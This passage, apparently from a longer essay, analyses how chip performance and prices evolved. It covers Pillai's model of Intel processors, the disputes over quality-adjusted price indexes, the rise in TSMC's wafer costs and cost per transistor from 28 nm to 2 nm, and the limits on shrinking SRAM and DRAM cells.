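Equipment makers supply the machines that print smaller transistors, and chip designers decide how to use those transistors. In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai separated their contributions to performance using data on 453 Intel processors released between 1971 and 2008. In the model, performance grows (1 + 2α) times as fast as transistor length shrinks. The 1 reflects the faster switching of shorter transistors. The 2 reflects the number of transistors, which rises with the inverse square of their length, and α measures how well designers turn extra transistors into performance. At α = 0.5, for example, doubling the number of transistors raises performance by about 40%.

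| Period | Annual growth in performance | Average time between new generations of equipment at Intel | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1989 | 28% | 4.4 years | 0.53 |
| 1990–2000 | 50% | about 2 years | 0.78 |
| 2001–2008 | 23% | about 2 years | 0.14 |

Equipment makers drove most of the acceleration. Their pace of innovation rose by a factor of 2.1, while better design contributed a factor of 1.2. Together these exceed the observed 1.8-fold rise in the growth rate, and Pillai attributes the difference to factors outside the model. After 2000, equipment makers innovated at nearly the same pace, but the design factor halved. By these estimates, a 30% shrink raised performance about 2.5-fold in the 1990s but only 1.6-fold afterwards.

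Pillai attributes the drop in α to heat, which forced Intel to abandon its old designs for multicore ones. But "design" is a slightly unfair label for α, because the formula assumes that every smaller transistor still brings its full gain in speed. When that gain faded, the loss could only appear as a lower α. Performance after 2000 grew 1.28 times as fast as transistor length shrank. If smaller transistors had brought no extra speed, the whole 1.28 would be 2α, and α would be 0.64, which is within the range of the earlier periods. Clock speeds did keep rising until about 2004, so the true α is somewhere between Pillai's estimate and 0.64.

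Pillai's growth rates come from speed tests and involve no prices. Whatever was wrong with the price statistics, they can't have created this slowdown.

### How a price index can miss a better chip

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' producer price index tracks the prices that domestic producers receive. According to Flamm, the index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year from 1995 to 2004, 38% a year from 2005 to 2007, 11% a year from 2007 to 2011, and 3% a year from 2011 to early 2015, when the Bureau stopped publishing it.

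Byrne and colleagues found this hard to square with the engineering. Intel had introduced a new node every 1.9 years on average both before and after 2004, and performance was still rising by more than a quarter each year. They suspected the Bureau's method, a matched-model index, which works as follows:

1. Find the chips that were on sale in both of two successive periods.
2. Divide each chip's new price by its old price.
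3. Average these ratios.
4. Multiply the index by the average, then repeat for the next pair of periods.

The Bureau compares each chip only with itself, which holds quality constant. But a new chip has no earlier price, so it doesn't enter the calculation until its second period. Its arrival lowers the index only if the maker cuts the prices of older chips in response.

Suppose chip A costs $200 and scores 100 on a speed test. A year later the maker launches chip B, which also costs $200 but scores 150. If the maker cuts A to $133, both chips offer the same performance per dollar, and the index falls by a third, as it should. If the maker leaves A at $200, the index doesn't move. By the following year A is no longer sold, and the Bureau compares B with itself, again at $200. Buyers now get 50% more performance for their money, but the index never fell.

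Intel became less likely to cut a chip's list price after launch. Byrne and colleagues found that it cut the price within a year for every desktop chip launched in 2000 and 2001, about 60% of those launched from 2004 to 2009, and about 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2012. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, give an example. Intel listed its i3-2100 at $120 from its launch in early 2011 until discontinuing it two years later. Its replacement, the i3-3210, cost $117, ran slightly faster and used less power. A strict matched-model index would record no price change.

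In this case the index would have missed only a small improvement. The example shows that the method was biased, but not by how much.

### Comparing different chips in the same regression

Byrne and colleagues collected Intel's list prices for 373 desktop processors introduced between 2000 and 2013, and found SPEC scores for 177 of them. They then estimated a hedonic index, a quality-adjusted index that uses a regression to compare different products. For each pair of neighbouring years they fitted:

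ln(price) = a + b·ln(SPEC score) + d·D

D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient b measures how much more buyers pay for a faster chip, and d measures how much the price of a chip with a given score changed between the two years. The annual price change is roughly e^d − 1. A new chip therefore affects the estimate as soon as it appears, even if the maker keeps its older chips at the same prices.

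Their preferred version uses only each chip's first four quarterly prices. They reasoned that Intel might be giving large customers growing discounts on older chips without changing the list prices. Or customers might actually be charged the list prices, in which case few would be buying older chips. Either way, including list prices for older chips would make chip prices appear to fall too slowly.

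| Index for microprocessors | Annual fall, 2000–2004 | Annual fall, 2004–2009 | Annual fall, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official matched-model index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Adjusted for SPEC score, early prices only | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Adjusted for SPEC score, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Adjusted for technical characteristics, early prices only | 41% | 18% | 14% |

All the indexes agree until 2004, while Intel was still cutting the prices of its older chips. Byrne and colleagues conclude that prices kept falling just as fast after 2004 and that the official index was badly misleading. They reject the index in the last row because it implies that chips hardly improved after that year. Its quality measure closely follows clock speed, so it misses gains that designers made in other ways.

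Even if their preferred index is right, it shows prices falling at a nearly constant rate of 42–46% a year in all three periods, not at an accelerating one. That is slower than the 62% a year in Flamm's earlier figures for Intel processors in the late 1990s.

The yearly falls behind the 42% average also varied widely. The coefficients imply falls of roughly 35%, 64%, 36% and 22%. The 64% fall, from 2010 to 2011, made up nearly half of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the last year's fall was the smallest in the whole series.

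The index can also fall faster than the price of a unit of performance. In the regressions for 2009–2013, b is about 2.6, so a chip that scored 10% higher sold for about 28% more. If a later chip is 10% faster at the same price, the regression counts this as a 22% price cut, although the price of a unit of performance has fallen by only 9%. The 22% may be a fair estimate of what the improvement was worth to buyers, but a singularity model built on performance per dollar should use the 9%. Byrne and colleagues report that the average list price of new chips fell by 11% a year between 2000 and 2013. Combined with their estimate of 29% annual growth in performance after 2004, this means the price of a unit of performance fell by about 31% a year. That is still fast, but the estimate depends on the chips that had SPEC scores, whose launch prices fell much more than those of the other chips.

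### Evidence from other chips and from shops

Flamm thinks the slowdown was real, and part of his evidence comes from products other than Intel processors. Korean export prices for DRAM fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose by 2% a year until the end of 2016. For flash memory, the annual fall shrank from 27% to 13%. Flamm also cites Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, who found that the quality-adjusted price contract manufacturers charge for processed wafers fell by 16% in 2005 but by only 8% in 2010.

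Flamm used list prices and technical characteristics to build his own hedonic index for Intel's desktop processors. It fell by 50% a year from late 2001 to early 2004, and by 3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. In between, it fell slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The lowest prices at internet retailers followed a similar pattern up to 2010, though with smaller falls.

Flamm also used the retail prices to test whether Intel had started secretly discounting old chips after 2006. If it had, he argued, some of the discount should have reached the shops, and retail prices should have dropped further below list as a chip aged. He compared list and retail prices for 163 processors in 1,580 monthly observations from 2000 to 2010. A chip's retail price did fall relative to its list price, by about 0.6% a month, but it had also done so before 2006, and he found no significant change in the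 relationship.

This is the only direct evidence on what anyone outside Intel's large customers paid, and it counts against the discount theory without refuting it. Only about a fifth of Intel's processors were sold boxed, mostly to small computer makers and retailers, and Byrne and colleagues point out that Intel could have charged these buyers the list price while giving the largest computer makers a better deal. Flamm's retail data also stop just after 2010, which he sees as the best date for a change in Intel's pricing, so they cover little of the period after the change.

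List prices were unreliable even before 2006. European antitrust investigators found that Intel had given large customers heavy discounts on new chips, some through undisclosed rebates. According to one report, Intel gave the computer maker Dell $4.3 billion in rebates from 2003 to 2007. These findings make secret discounts more plausible in general, but they also weaken the case for trusting the list prices of new chips. The index that Byrne and colleagues prefer is reliable despite such discounts only if the discounts did not change systematically over time.

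Even accurate price data would not measure technical progress directly, because prices also depend on profit margins. Suppose a chip costs $100 to make and sells for $200. If better manufacturing cuts the cost to $70 and the price stays at $200, the price index shows no progress because the seller has kept the whole gain. Pillai cites a 2008 warning from Ana Aizcorbe, writing with Oliner and Sichel, that economists can mistake changes in demand or competition for changes in technical progress. Flamm reports that Intel began a determined effort to raise its profit margins around 2010, when its rival AMD had become much weaker. He accepts that slower innovation, wider margins or both could explain the slowdown in his index.

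### What the later work found

The Bureau tested the rival methods on comparable data. Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, first reproduced the Byrne result for 2009–2013 and got a faster fall of 45% a year. They then replaced the single-task SPEC score with the score for many simultaneous tasks, and the estimated fall shrank to 30% a year. Byrne and colleagues had reported that this substitution made little difference.

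It matters because extra cores barely affect the single-task score. Intel's two-core i3-6100, which cost $117, scored 73 on that test, and its eight-core i7-5960X, which cost $999, scored 72. On the test with many tasks they scored 132 and 328. A regression that uses only the single-task scores cannot explain the price difference.

When Sawyer and So controlled for both SPEC scores along with the number of cores, clock speed, power, memory, graphics and other features, the estimated annual price decline shrank to 9%. They ran all 512 possible combinations of their nine controls and found an average decline of 14% a year. The Byrne version gave the steepest decline.

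The 9% figure has problems too. In the regression with all nine controls, a higher single-task score goes with a *lower* price in every year, which can't reflect what buyers want. The controls overlap so much that the regression can't separate their effects. It predicts the price differences between chips very well, but its estimate of the value of improvement over time could still be wrong.

For the official index, Sawyer and So used a different speed test, PassMark, and a statistical procedure to choose the other controls each quarter by how well they predicted prices left out of the estimate. By this method, which the Bureau adopted in January 2018, prices fell an average of 11% a year from 2009 to 2017. Their quarterly figures imply that the decline slowed from about 18% a year up to early 2013 to about 4% a year after that.

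Adams and Sawyer's figures allow a rough check without any regression. Among Intel processors listed at $200 to $299, the average PassMark score rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. At a roughly constant price, performance per dollar grew by about 11.5% a year, doubling in a little over six years. Adams and Sawyer also compared four ways of calculating a hedonic index from the same controls. For the last quarter of 2017, all four showed prices falling, by between 1.7% and 2.1%, while the matched-model index showed no change. They conclude that no formula has a "special claim to giving the one true inflation rate", but the choice among these four matters far less than the choice of quality measure.

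Only Intel could supply the missing data needed to settle the dispute over its discounts. Most of the gap between the 42% and the much lower hedonic figures comes from differences in method, because all three teams started from Intel's list prices and differed mainly over what makes one chip better than another. The choice of product also matters, since even a perfect price index for desktop processors would be a poor guide to memory or to the AI chips that later became the main measure of progress in computing.

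On balance, the official index did miss real improvements, but even after correcting for them, chip prices fell more slowly than in the late 1990s. The most credible estimates for 2009–2013 show prices falling about 10% to 30% a year, faster than the official 6% but at most half the late-1990s rate.

Byrne and colleagues had one piece of evidence that Intel's pricing could not distort, which was that a new node arrived every two years. That pace held until the 14 nm node in 2014. In 2015 Intel's chief executive acknowledged that the cycle had stretched to about two and a half years, and by 2018 Flamm expected the wait for Intel's next node to be close to four years.

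## 2012 to 2026: what a transistor costs to make, from 28 nm to 2 nm

While Intel struggled to reach its next node, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took the lead in manufacturing. TSMC is a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other companies' designs, and its customers include Apple, Nvidia and AMD. It began mass production at 28 nm around 2012 and at 2 nm in 2025. Its transistors became much denser over those years, but people in the industry disagree about whether they became cheaper to make.

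Transistors get cheaper only if their density rises faster than the cost of a wafer. Engineers once expected every new node to cut the cost of a transistor by about 30%.

### Why wafers became more expensive

Around 2012, factories printed patterns with ultraviolet light of 193 nm wavelength. A single exposure could not separate wires less than about 80 nm apart, centre to centre. To print finer patterns, manufacturers turned to multiple patterning, in which one mask prints every other line and another prints the lines in between. Each layer made this way needs two masks and two rounds of exposure and etching, and the second pattern must line up with the first to within a few nanometres. Scotten Jones, who models the costs of chip factories, wrote on SemiWiki that foundries adopted this method at 20 nm for the gates, the contacts and the lowest levels of wiring, which "dramatically increased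 mask counts and cost".

The transistors also had to change shape. In a flat transistor the gate controls only the surface of the channel, and as gates got shorter, current leaked through the silicon underneath. In the newer design the channel is a fin that stands up from the wafer, so the gate can wrap around three sides and shut off the whole channel. According to Scotten Jones, fins simplify the process in some ways but are very hard to form accurately enough for a high yield. The foundries introduced fins at 16 nm but kept the wire widths of the 20 nm node, so customers got a better transistor with almost no gain in density.

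Manufacturers hoped that extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography would bring costs back down. Its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, short enough for one exposure to replace several. Scotten Jones's early forecast for 7 nm assumed that EUV would be ready and that a wafer might cost less than at 10 nm, but TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018 without it. Once EUV arrived, foundries used it on more and more layers. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) reports that the first version of TSMC's 3 nm process used about 25 EUV layers, almost double the number at 5 nm. That version was expensive and had poor yields, so TSMC developed a second one with 19 EUV layers.

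At 2 nm, TSMC replaced fins with gate-all-around transistors. The channel is now a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet on all four sides, which reduces leakage further. The change also makes much of the older equipment obsolete. Bajarin (2026) writes in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* that chipmakers could reuse 60–70% of their tools at the last major transition, but that this share is now collapsing.

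An EUV machine costs about $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, and *Google Data Indicates Transistor Costs Are Expected to Increase* puts the newer, higher-resolution version at $300–400 million. Patel and Ahmad estimate that equipment makes up about 80% of a factory's initial cost. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* cites estimates by the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) that a factory able to process 50,000 wafers a month costs about $20 billion for 3 nm and $28 billion for 2 nm. Bajarin's figures for the same capacity are $16 billion at 5 nm and $28–30 billion at 2 nm and beyond.

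If a factory runs at full capacity for five years, it makes three million wafers. On the IBS figures, construction and equipment then cost roughly $6,700 per wafer at 3 nm and $9,300 at 2 nm. IBS expects the price of a wafer to rise by $10,000. Construction and equipment would account for about $2,700 of that, and materials, running costs and profit would have to account for the rest.

Few companies can afford such factories. Scotten Jones compiled data from twelve companies on processes from 130 nm to 7 nm. GlobalFoundries, one of the largest foundries, gave up on 7 nm in 2018. In *Clash of the Foundries*, Patel and Koch (2024) discuss only four contenders at 2 nm: TSMC, Samsung, Intel and a Japanese newcomer, Rapidus. They add that TSMC was then making every noteworthy leading-edge logic chip, including Intel's. In the second quarter of 2025, TSMC had 70.3% of the foundry market and Samsung,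 in second place, had 7.3%, according to PhoneArena. A company in that position can raise its prices by more than its costs rise.

### The claim that costs stopped falling at 28 nm

Zvi Or-Bach (2014), who runs the chip-technology company MonolithIC 3D, wrote that Moore's law had already ended at 28 nm. He said manufacturers could still double the number of transistors on a chip, "but not at lower cost".

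Or-Bach used charts from Nvidia, GlobalFoundries and IBS to argue that the rising price of wafers was cancelling out the gains in density. He thought the parts of a chip other than logic were a bigger problem. On-chip memory took up more than 65% of an average chip's area, and it shrank only 1.1-fold between 28 nm and the 16/14 nm generation, while logic could in principle shrink fourfold. Input and output circuits took up at least another 10% and hardly shrank at all.

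Suppose a chip is 65% memory, 10% input and output, and 25% logic. After the move it needs 0.59 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.75 of its old area. Density rises by a third instead of fourfold, so if a wafer costs a third more, each transistor costs as much as before.

The result depends heavily on those shares. In a 2024 talk he wrote up on SemiWiki, Scotten Jones examined ten real chips of the 7 nm and 5 nm classes and found that logic filled almost half the area and memory slightly less than a third. With 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% everything else, the same shrink would raise density by two-thirds. Or-Bach's qualitative point still holds, since even this increase is far less than fourfold.

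Nearly ten years later, at the International Electron Devices Meeting in December 2023, Milind Shah of Google, a large buyer of chips, supported the claim. Or-Bach reported Shah as saying that the usual 0.7-fold fall in transistor cost had "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Shah's chart showed that the cost of 100 million gates (small logic circuits, each made of a few transistors) was flat or slightly rising relative to their cost at 28 nm.

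Google designs chips and pays foundries to make them, so its figures probably reflect wafer prices, which include the foundry's profit. They are good evidence of what customers pay but weaker evidence of what manufacturing costs.

Much of the earlier support came from IBS, whose estimates changed direction twice. In 2012 it projected that the cost per gate would rise at 20 nm and 16/14 nm. Writing for IBS in *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, Handel Jones (2015) then said that 10 nm showed "a different pattern". A year later, *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Or-Bach, 2016) reported an IBS table in which gate costs rose with every generation of fin transistors. IBS had presented that table at an event devoted to a competing technology. Or-Bach had an interest too, because his company develops ways of stacking transistors in layers, which he recommended as the alternative to further shrinking.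 But Samsung, which was selling chips with fin transistors, also said in 2016 that 28 nm would have the lowest cost per transistor of any node.

### Why Intel and the cost modellers disagreed

William Holt, then head of manufacturing at Intel, agreed in *Moore's Law* (2016) that the cost per square millimetre of finished silicon was rising at an accelerating rate. But he wrote that Intel had compensated by increasing density more than usual, so cost per transistor was still falling along its historical trend.

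Scotten Jones's model initially showed the foundries' cost per gate still falling at 28 nm and 20 nm, rising slightly at 16 nm, and falling a little at 10 nm. In a later talk, also described on SemiWiki, he treated 16 nm as a pause, after which reductions would resume at the historical rate. He noted that his curve lay exactly on top of Intel's, and that GlobalFoundries also reported a lower cost per transistor at 7 nm than at 14 nm. GlobalFoundries cancelled its 7 nm process before mass production, however, so its figure is weak evidence.

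Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. Intel shrank its fins and wires together between 22 nm and 14 nm, while the foundries changed the transistor and left the wires alone, so their costs could differ in the same years. Holt and Scotten Jones calculated the cost of logic transistors, whereas Or-Bach's more pessimistic argument was about whole chips. Scotten Jones modelled the cost of running a new factory in Taiwan at 40,000 wafers a month, while a customer such as Google pays the foundry's price.

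Holt's trend also shows the change in cost per node rather than per year. If cost halves at every node, it falls by 29% a year when nodes arrive every two years, but by only 16% a year when they arrive every four. Intel could therefore stay on Holt's trend while its yearly rate of improvement fell by almost half.

The optimists' forecasts for later nodes did badly. *More Moore* (2016), from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the successor to the industry's 1990s roadmaps, set targets for each new node. Area was to fall by more than half and wafer cost to rise by less than 30%, so that a shrunken chip would cost 30–35% less. New Electronics' *A question of scale* reports that the design-software company Synopsys similarly forecast that wafer costs would rise by an average of 13% per node and cost per transistor would fall by 32%, all the way to 1 nm.

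TSMC's 3 nm process fell far short of this. Patel and Ahmad estimate that a wafer cost about 35% more than at 5 nm and that density rose by 56% at best, which makes a transistor about 15% cheaper. They call this the weakest improvement for a major process in more than fifty years. For a typical mix of logic, memory and analog circuits, density rose by only about 30%, and cost per transistor was roughly flat.

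### What density and wafer prices show

TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, but trade journalists have collected estimates for most nodes. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* lists $3,000 for a 28 nm wafer in 2014, $10,000 for 7 nm in 2018 and $16,000 for 5 nm in 2020. Live in the Future, a little-known website, combines similar prices with commonly quoted densities to get a price per billion transistors. Its figures are for a wafer entirely covered in logic with no defects, so real transistors cost more, but the figures are still useful for comparing nodes.

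One of those densities, the usual figure of 171 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 5 nm process, is wrong. According to Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, people calculated it by multiplying the known density at 7 nm by TSMC's claimed improvement, and nobody had measured it. Patel and Ahmad put the true gain in logic density at about 52%, against TSMC's claim of 84%, and the error carries over into every later node. The corrected columns below use gains of 52% at 5 nm, 56% at 3 nm and 15–23% at 2 nm.

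| Node | Year | Estimated wafer price | Usual density (millions per mm²) | Price per billion transistors | Corrected density | Corrected price per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | $3,000 | 15 | $2.77 | 15 | $2.77 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | $4,600 | 29 | $2.25 | 29 | $2.25 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | $6,000 | 48 | $1.76 | 48 | $1.76 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 | 91 | $1.55 | 91 | $1.55 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 | 171 | $1.32 | 139 | $1.63 |
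| 3 nm | 2022 | $20,000 | 292 | $0.97 | 216 | $1.31 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | $30,000 | 359 | $1.18 | 249–266 | $1.60–1.71 |

With the usual densities, the price per transistor kept falling until 3 nm. With the corrected densities, it fell by 44% between 28 nm and 7 nm, or about 8% a year, and has since gone up and down without a clear trend. By the same website's figures, it fell by about 18% a year between 2004 and 2011.

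The decline in the price of a logic transistor seems to have slowed sharply around 28 nm and stopped around 7 nm. Or-Bach was too early, at least for logic, and those who expected a return to the historical rate were wrong. The dates are approximate because all the wafer prices are estimates. The 28 nm price also dates from when the process was already mature, while most of the others date from early production, when wafers are more expensive. This makes the decline after 28 nm look smaller than it was.

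Transistor costs calculated from Apple's phone chips, including memory and everything else on the chip, fit the corrected figures well. Density, the transistor count divided by the chip's area, rose 1.86-fold from the 16 nm chip of 2016 to the 10 nm chip of 2017, then 1.69-fold to the 7 nm chip of 2018 and 1.62-fold to the 5 nm chip of 2020. At the wafer prices in the table, a transistor became about 30% cheaper at 10 nm and only about 1% cheaper at each of the next two nodes.

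Density growth has slowed too. Logic density grew by about 29% a year between 28 nm and 7 nm, and by about 16% a year between 7 nm and 2 nm, so the doubling time lengthened from 2.7 years to more than four and a half. The absolute gain still increased, as TSMC added 76 million transistors per square millimetre in the first seven years and about 160–175 million in the next seven. Fred Chen plots the same slowdown node by node in *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes*, with gains dropping below the classic doubling from 5 nm onwards.

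### A roadmap that slipped by five years

On the corrected figures, TSMC's logic density rose 1.8-fold to 1.9-fold between 2020 and 2025. Density had doubled roughly every two to two and a half years for half a century, and even the slower rate would have meant a fourfold rise over those five years. In 2021 there was still a reasonable case that the trend would continue, given that record and the many earlier predictions of the end of Moore's law that had proved wrong.

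The IRDS also pushed back its own schedule. One of its main measures is the half-pitch, which is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires. The earlier roadmap expected an 8 nm half-pitch in 2028 and implied roughly a billion transistors per square millimetre. The later version expects 8 nm in 2033 and 7 nm in 2034. In 2024, Scotten Jones forecast about 757 million transistors per square millimetre by 2034, up from under 300 million at the time. At that rate, density grows by about 10% a year or slightly more and doubles in around seven years.

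According to the roadmap's editors, engineers had less need to squeeze the wires together because they had found other ways to improve chips, which is partly reassuring. One example is backside power delivery, which moves the power lines to the underside of the wafer. This frees space between the signal wires, so each circuit takes less area without any feature getting smaller. Another is advanced packaging, which joins several small chips closely enough that they work almost like one chip.

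The delay might therefore mean that shrinking has become too hard, or that easier options came along first. The first explanation fits the density figures better, since alternatives that fully replaced shrinking should have raised density. Packaging is an exception, because it puts more transistors into a product without packing them more densely on the chip or making each one cheaper. It can still save money, since manufacturers can make the parts that shrink badly on older, cheaper wafers. In a 2021 paper with Synopsys, Scotten Jones estimated that splitting a large chip this way could halve its cost, but he describes this as a one-time benefit.

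### At 2 nm, the answer depends on an unpublished price

TSMC's 2 nm process was in full production by July 2026, and one plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month, according to Sohail (2026), in *TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing*. Transistor density is about 15% higher than at 3 nm for a chip with a mix of circuits, or about 23% higher for logic. This gain is small by past standards, so even a modest increase in the price of a wafer can cancel the saving per transistor.

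The most common estimate is that a wafer costs $30,000 at 2 nm and $20,000 at 3 nm. Design & Reuse describes this jump as a break with decades of falling cost per transistor. But PhoneArena cites a report from Taiwan that 3 nm wafers already cost $25,000–27,000, which would make the increase only 10–20%. Patel and Ahmad had already dismissed the $20,000 figure for 3 nm as a rumour in 2022. Tom's Hardware also mentions a lower projection of $25,000 for 2 nm.

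Dividing the change in wafer price by the change in density gives the change in cost per transistor, if yields stay the same:

| 3 nm wafer | 2 nm wafer | Change per transistor if density rises 15% | Change per transistor if density rises 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $30,000 | 30% dearer | 22% dearer |
| $20,000 | $25,000 | 9% dearer | 2% dearer |
| $25,000 | $30,000 | 4% dearer | 2% cheaper |
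| $27,000 | $30,000 | 3% cheaper | 10% cheaper |

Nobody outside TSMC and its customers knows which row is right, so it is too early to say that 2 nm was the first node to make transistors more expensive. But even in the best case, the cost per transistor fell only 10%, well short of the old 30% per node. Since 2 nm took about three years to arrive, that is less than 4% a year.

Low yields could make the result worse. IBS estimates that an Apple phone chip would cost $85 at 2 nm, up from $50 at 3 nm. Tom's Hardware tried to reproduce these numbers for a 105 mm² chip, assuming 586 fit on a wafer. If 85% of them worked, each working chip would cost about $40 at 3 nm and $60 at 2 nm, so IBS must have assumed a larger chip or many more failures.

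In Bajarin's model of very large AI chips, where yield matters most, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 at 5 nm and about $11 on A16, TSMC's node after 2 nm. The 5 nm figure is more than three times the one in the table of nodes, but it is plausible. About sixty chips of 800 mm² fit on a wafer. If each holds 80 billion transistors, a $16,000 wafer costs $3.30 per billion transistors if every chip works and $5.60 if 60% do. Bajarin had to piece together wafer prices, yields and densities from many sources, and trusts the upward slope more than the exact level.

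Scotten Jones has also become more pessimistic. In the 2024 version of his model, the cost of a logic transistor rises at 2 nm because the shrink is small. It should fall again at 1.4 nm, where he expects a bigger shrink, then rise for one node when manufacturers start stacking one transistor on top of another, around 2029. He expects any overall reduction in transistor cost to be "modest". Jones had been one of the most confident defenders of falling costs, so his shift is stronger evidence of a real change than another prediction from Or-Bach would be.

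None of these figures includes the cost of designing a chip. HWCooling repeats an estimate from the *China Times* that developing a 2 nm chip could cost up to $725 million. That is about $7 a chip when spread over 100 million phones, but $145 when spread over five million AI chips. Early estimates like this tend to be too high. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* shows that IBS's figure for a 28 nm design later dropped from about $85 million to $51 million, and its figure for 16/14 nm from about $310 million to $106 million. High design costs mainly affect who can use a new node, and they are one reason many products have stayed at 28 nm.

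### Price increases for 2027 and the nodes after 2 nm

The price of a wafer also depends on TSMC's profit margin. PhoneArena reports that TSMC targets a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 53%. At that margin, a wafer that sells for $20,000 costs $9,400 to make. If TSMC raised its margin to 60% and its costs stayed the same, the price would rise 17.5% to $23,500. A change in margin could therefore explain all of a 10–20% price rise at 2 nm, with no change in the technology. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) analyses the yearly price rises and their effect on TSMC's margins.

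Foundry prices are about to go up again. In July 2026, sources told Nikkei Asia that TSMC would charge up to 10% more for both advanced and mature nodes from the start of 2027 (TechSpot, *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes*). Shilov's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (2026) reported a basic increase of 5–10% on advanced nodes, with another 10–15% for customers who want more capacity for high-performance chips than they originally ordered. By November, foundries were telling chip designers to expect increases of 10% to more than 20%, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026).

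The research firm TrendForce forecasts price increases of 5–20% across the industry, with the steepest for 8-inch wafers. Factories use these smaller wafers for old processes that have changed little in years, so harder manufacturing at the leading edge can't explain the steepest increases. TrendForce attributes the increases to higher manufacturing costs and to demand from AI and servers, which keeps capacity tight. They are therefore poor evidence of a technical slowdown, though they reduce performance per dollar.

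TSMC planned to introduce A16, a 1.6 nm-class node with backside power delivery, in 2026 and the 1.4 nm-class A14 in 2028. PhoneArena reports that A16 should make chips 8–10% faster, or let them use 15–20% less power at the same speed. According to HWCooling, TSMC was considering charging up to $45,000 for an A16 wafer, 50% more than the highest estimate for 2 nm. At that price, density would have to rise by 50% to keep the price per transistor from rising, and moving the power lines to the back of the chip is unlikely to achieve that.

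Intel could limit TSMC's power over prices if its own processes attract customers. Its 18A process, which it began using to make chips in 2025, combines gate-all-around transistors with backside power delivery. In July 2025, Intel warned investors that it might pause or abandon its next process, 14A, if it could not find a major outside customer. Intel could instead raise its own prices when TSMC does, and Li (2026), in *TSMC raises 2027 chip prices, giving Intel fresh pricing room*, describes industry discussion about whether it would.

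Bajarin thinks costs like these would once have forced a pause, or at least a drastic slowdown, at the leading edge. Demand from AI companies now prevents that. These companies judge a chip by how much computing the whole system delivers per watt and per dollar, so they will pay more for each transistor as long as the finished machine earns enough.

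## Memory chips: slower shrinking and the price surge of 2026

Memory makes up a large and growing part of the cost of such a machine. Processors mainly use two kinds, SRAM (static random-access memory) and DRAM. SRAM sits on the processor itself and is made of the same transistors as the logic around it, while DRAM comes on separate chips from specialised factories. SRAM is faster, but Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) estimate in *The Memory Wall* that it costs at least a hundred times as much per byte, so designers use it sparingly. Both kinds have become hard to shrink, for different physical reasons.

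### Why the SRAM cell stopped shrinking

An SRAM cell normally stores one bit in six transistors. Four of them form a loop that stays in one of two states, and the other two connect the loop to the wires that read and write it. The connecting transistors must be weak enough that a read doesn't flip the loop, but strong enough that a write does. This balance gets harder to maintain as transistors shrink, because random differences between transistors of the same design matter more at smaller sizes. A large processor has hundreds of millions of these cells, so designers have to allow for even very rare, large mismatches.

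When a memory cell is hard to write to, extra circuits can help by adjusting the voltages during the write. *A 37.8 Mb/mm² SRAM in Intel 18A Technology* describes such "write-assist" circuits for Intel's newest process. They make smaller cells usable but take up space.

TSMC's densest memory cell covered 0.021 square micrometres at 5 nm. The first version of its 3 nm process made the cell only about 5% smaller, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*. The second version returned the cell to exactly 0.021 square micrometres, as WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported, although logic was about 50% denser than at 5 nm.

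At 2 nm, SRAM density rose to about 38 megabits per square millimetre, 10–20% more than at 3 nm, depending on the 3 nm design. The gain came from shrinking the circuits around the cells, as Lapedus explains in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*. TSMC gives the cell size as 0.021 square micrometres, the same as at 5 nm, although Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* credits the gain to a smaller cell.

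That source of improvement is nearly used up. A square millimetre covered entirely with cells of this size would hold about 48 megabits, so the cells already fill about four-fifths of the block. Even if the surrounding circuits shrank to nothing, density would rise by only another 25%. According to IEEE Spectrum (2025), Intel has reached the same density with a cell of the same size, a gain of up to 23% for Intel.

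### Why the DRAM capacitor is hard to shrink

Robert Dennard, who later worked out Dennard scaling, invented the DRAM cell at IBM in 1967. It has one transistor and one capacitor, which stores electric charge. The capacitor represents a 1 when charged and a 0 when empty. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to read and restore each cell as often as every 32 milliseconds.

To read a cell, the chip switches on the cell's transistor, and the charge spreads into a wire that many cells share. This weakens the signal about fivefold. A circuit called a sense amplifier, at the end of the wire, then detects whether the cell held a 1 or a 0. A freshly written cell holds only about 40,000 electrons, so there is little room to reduce the charge.

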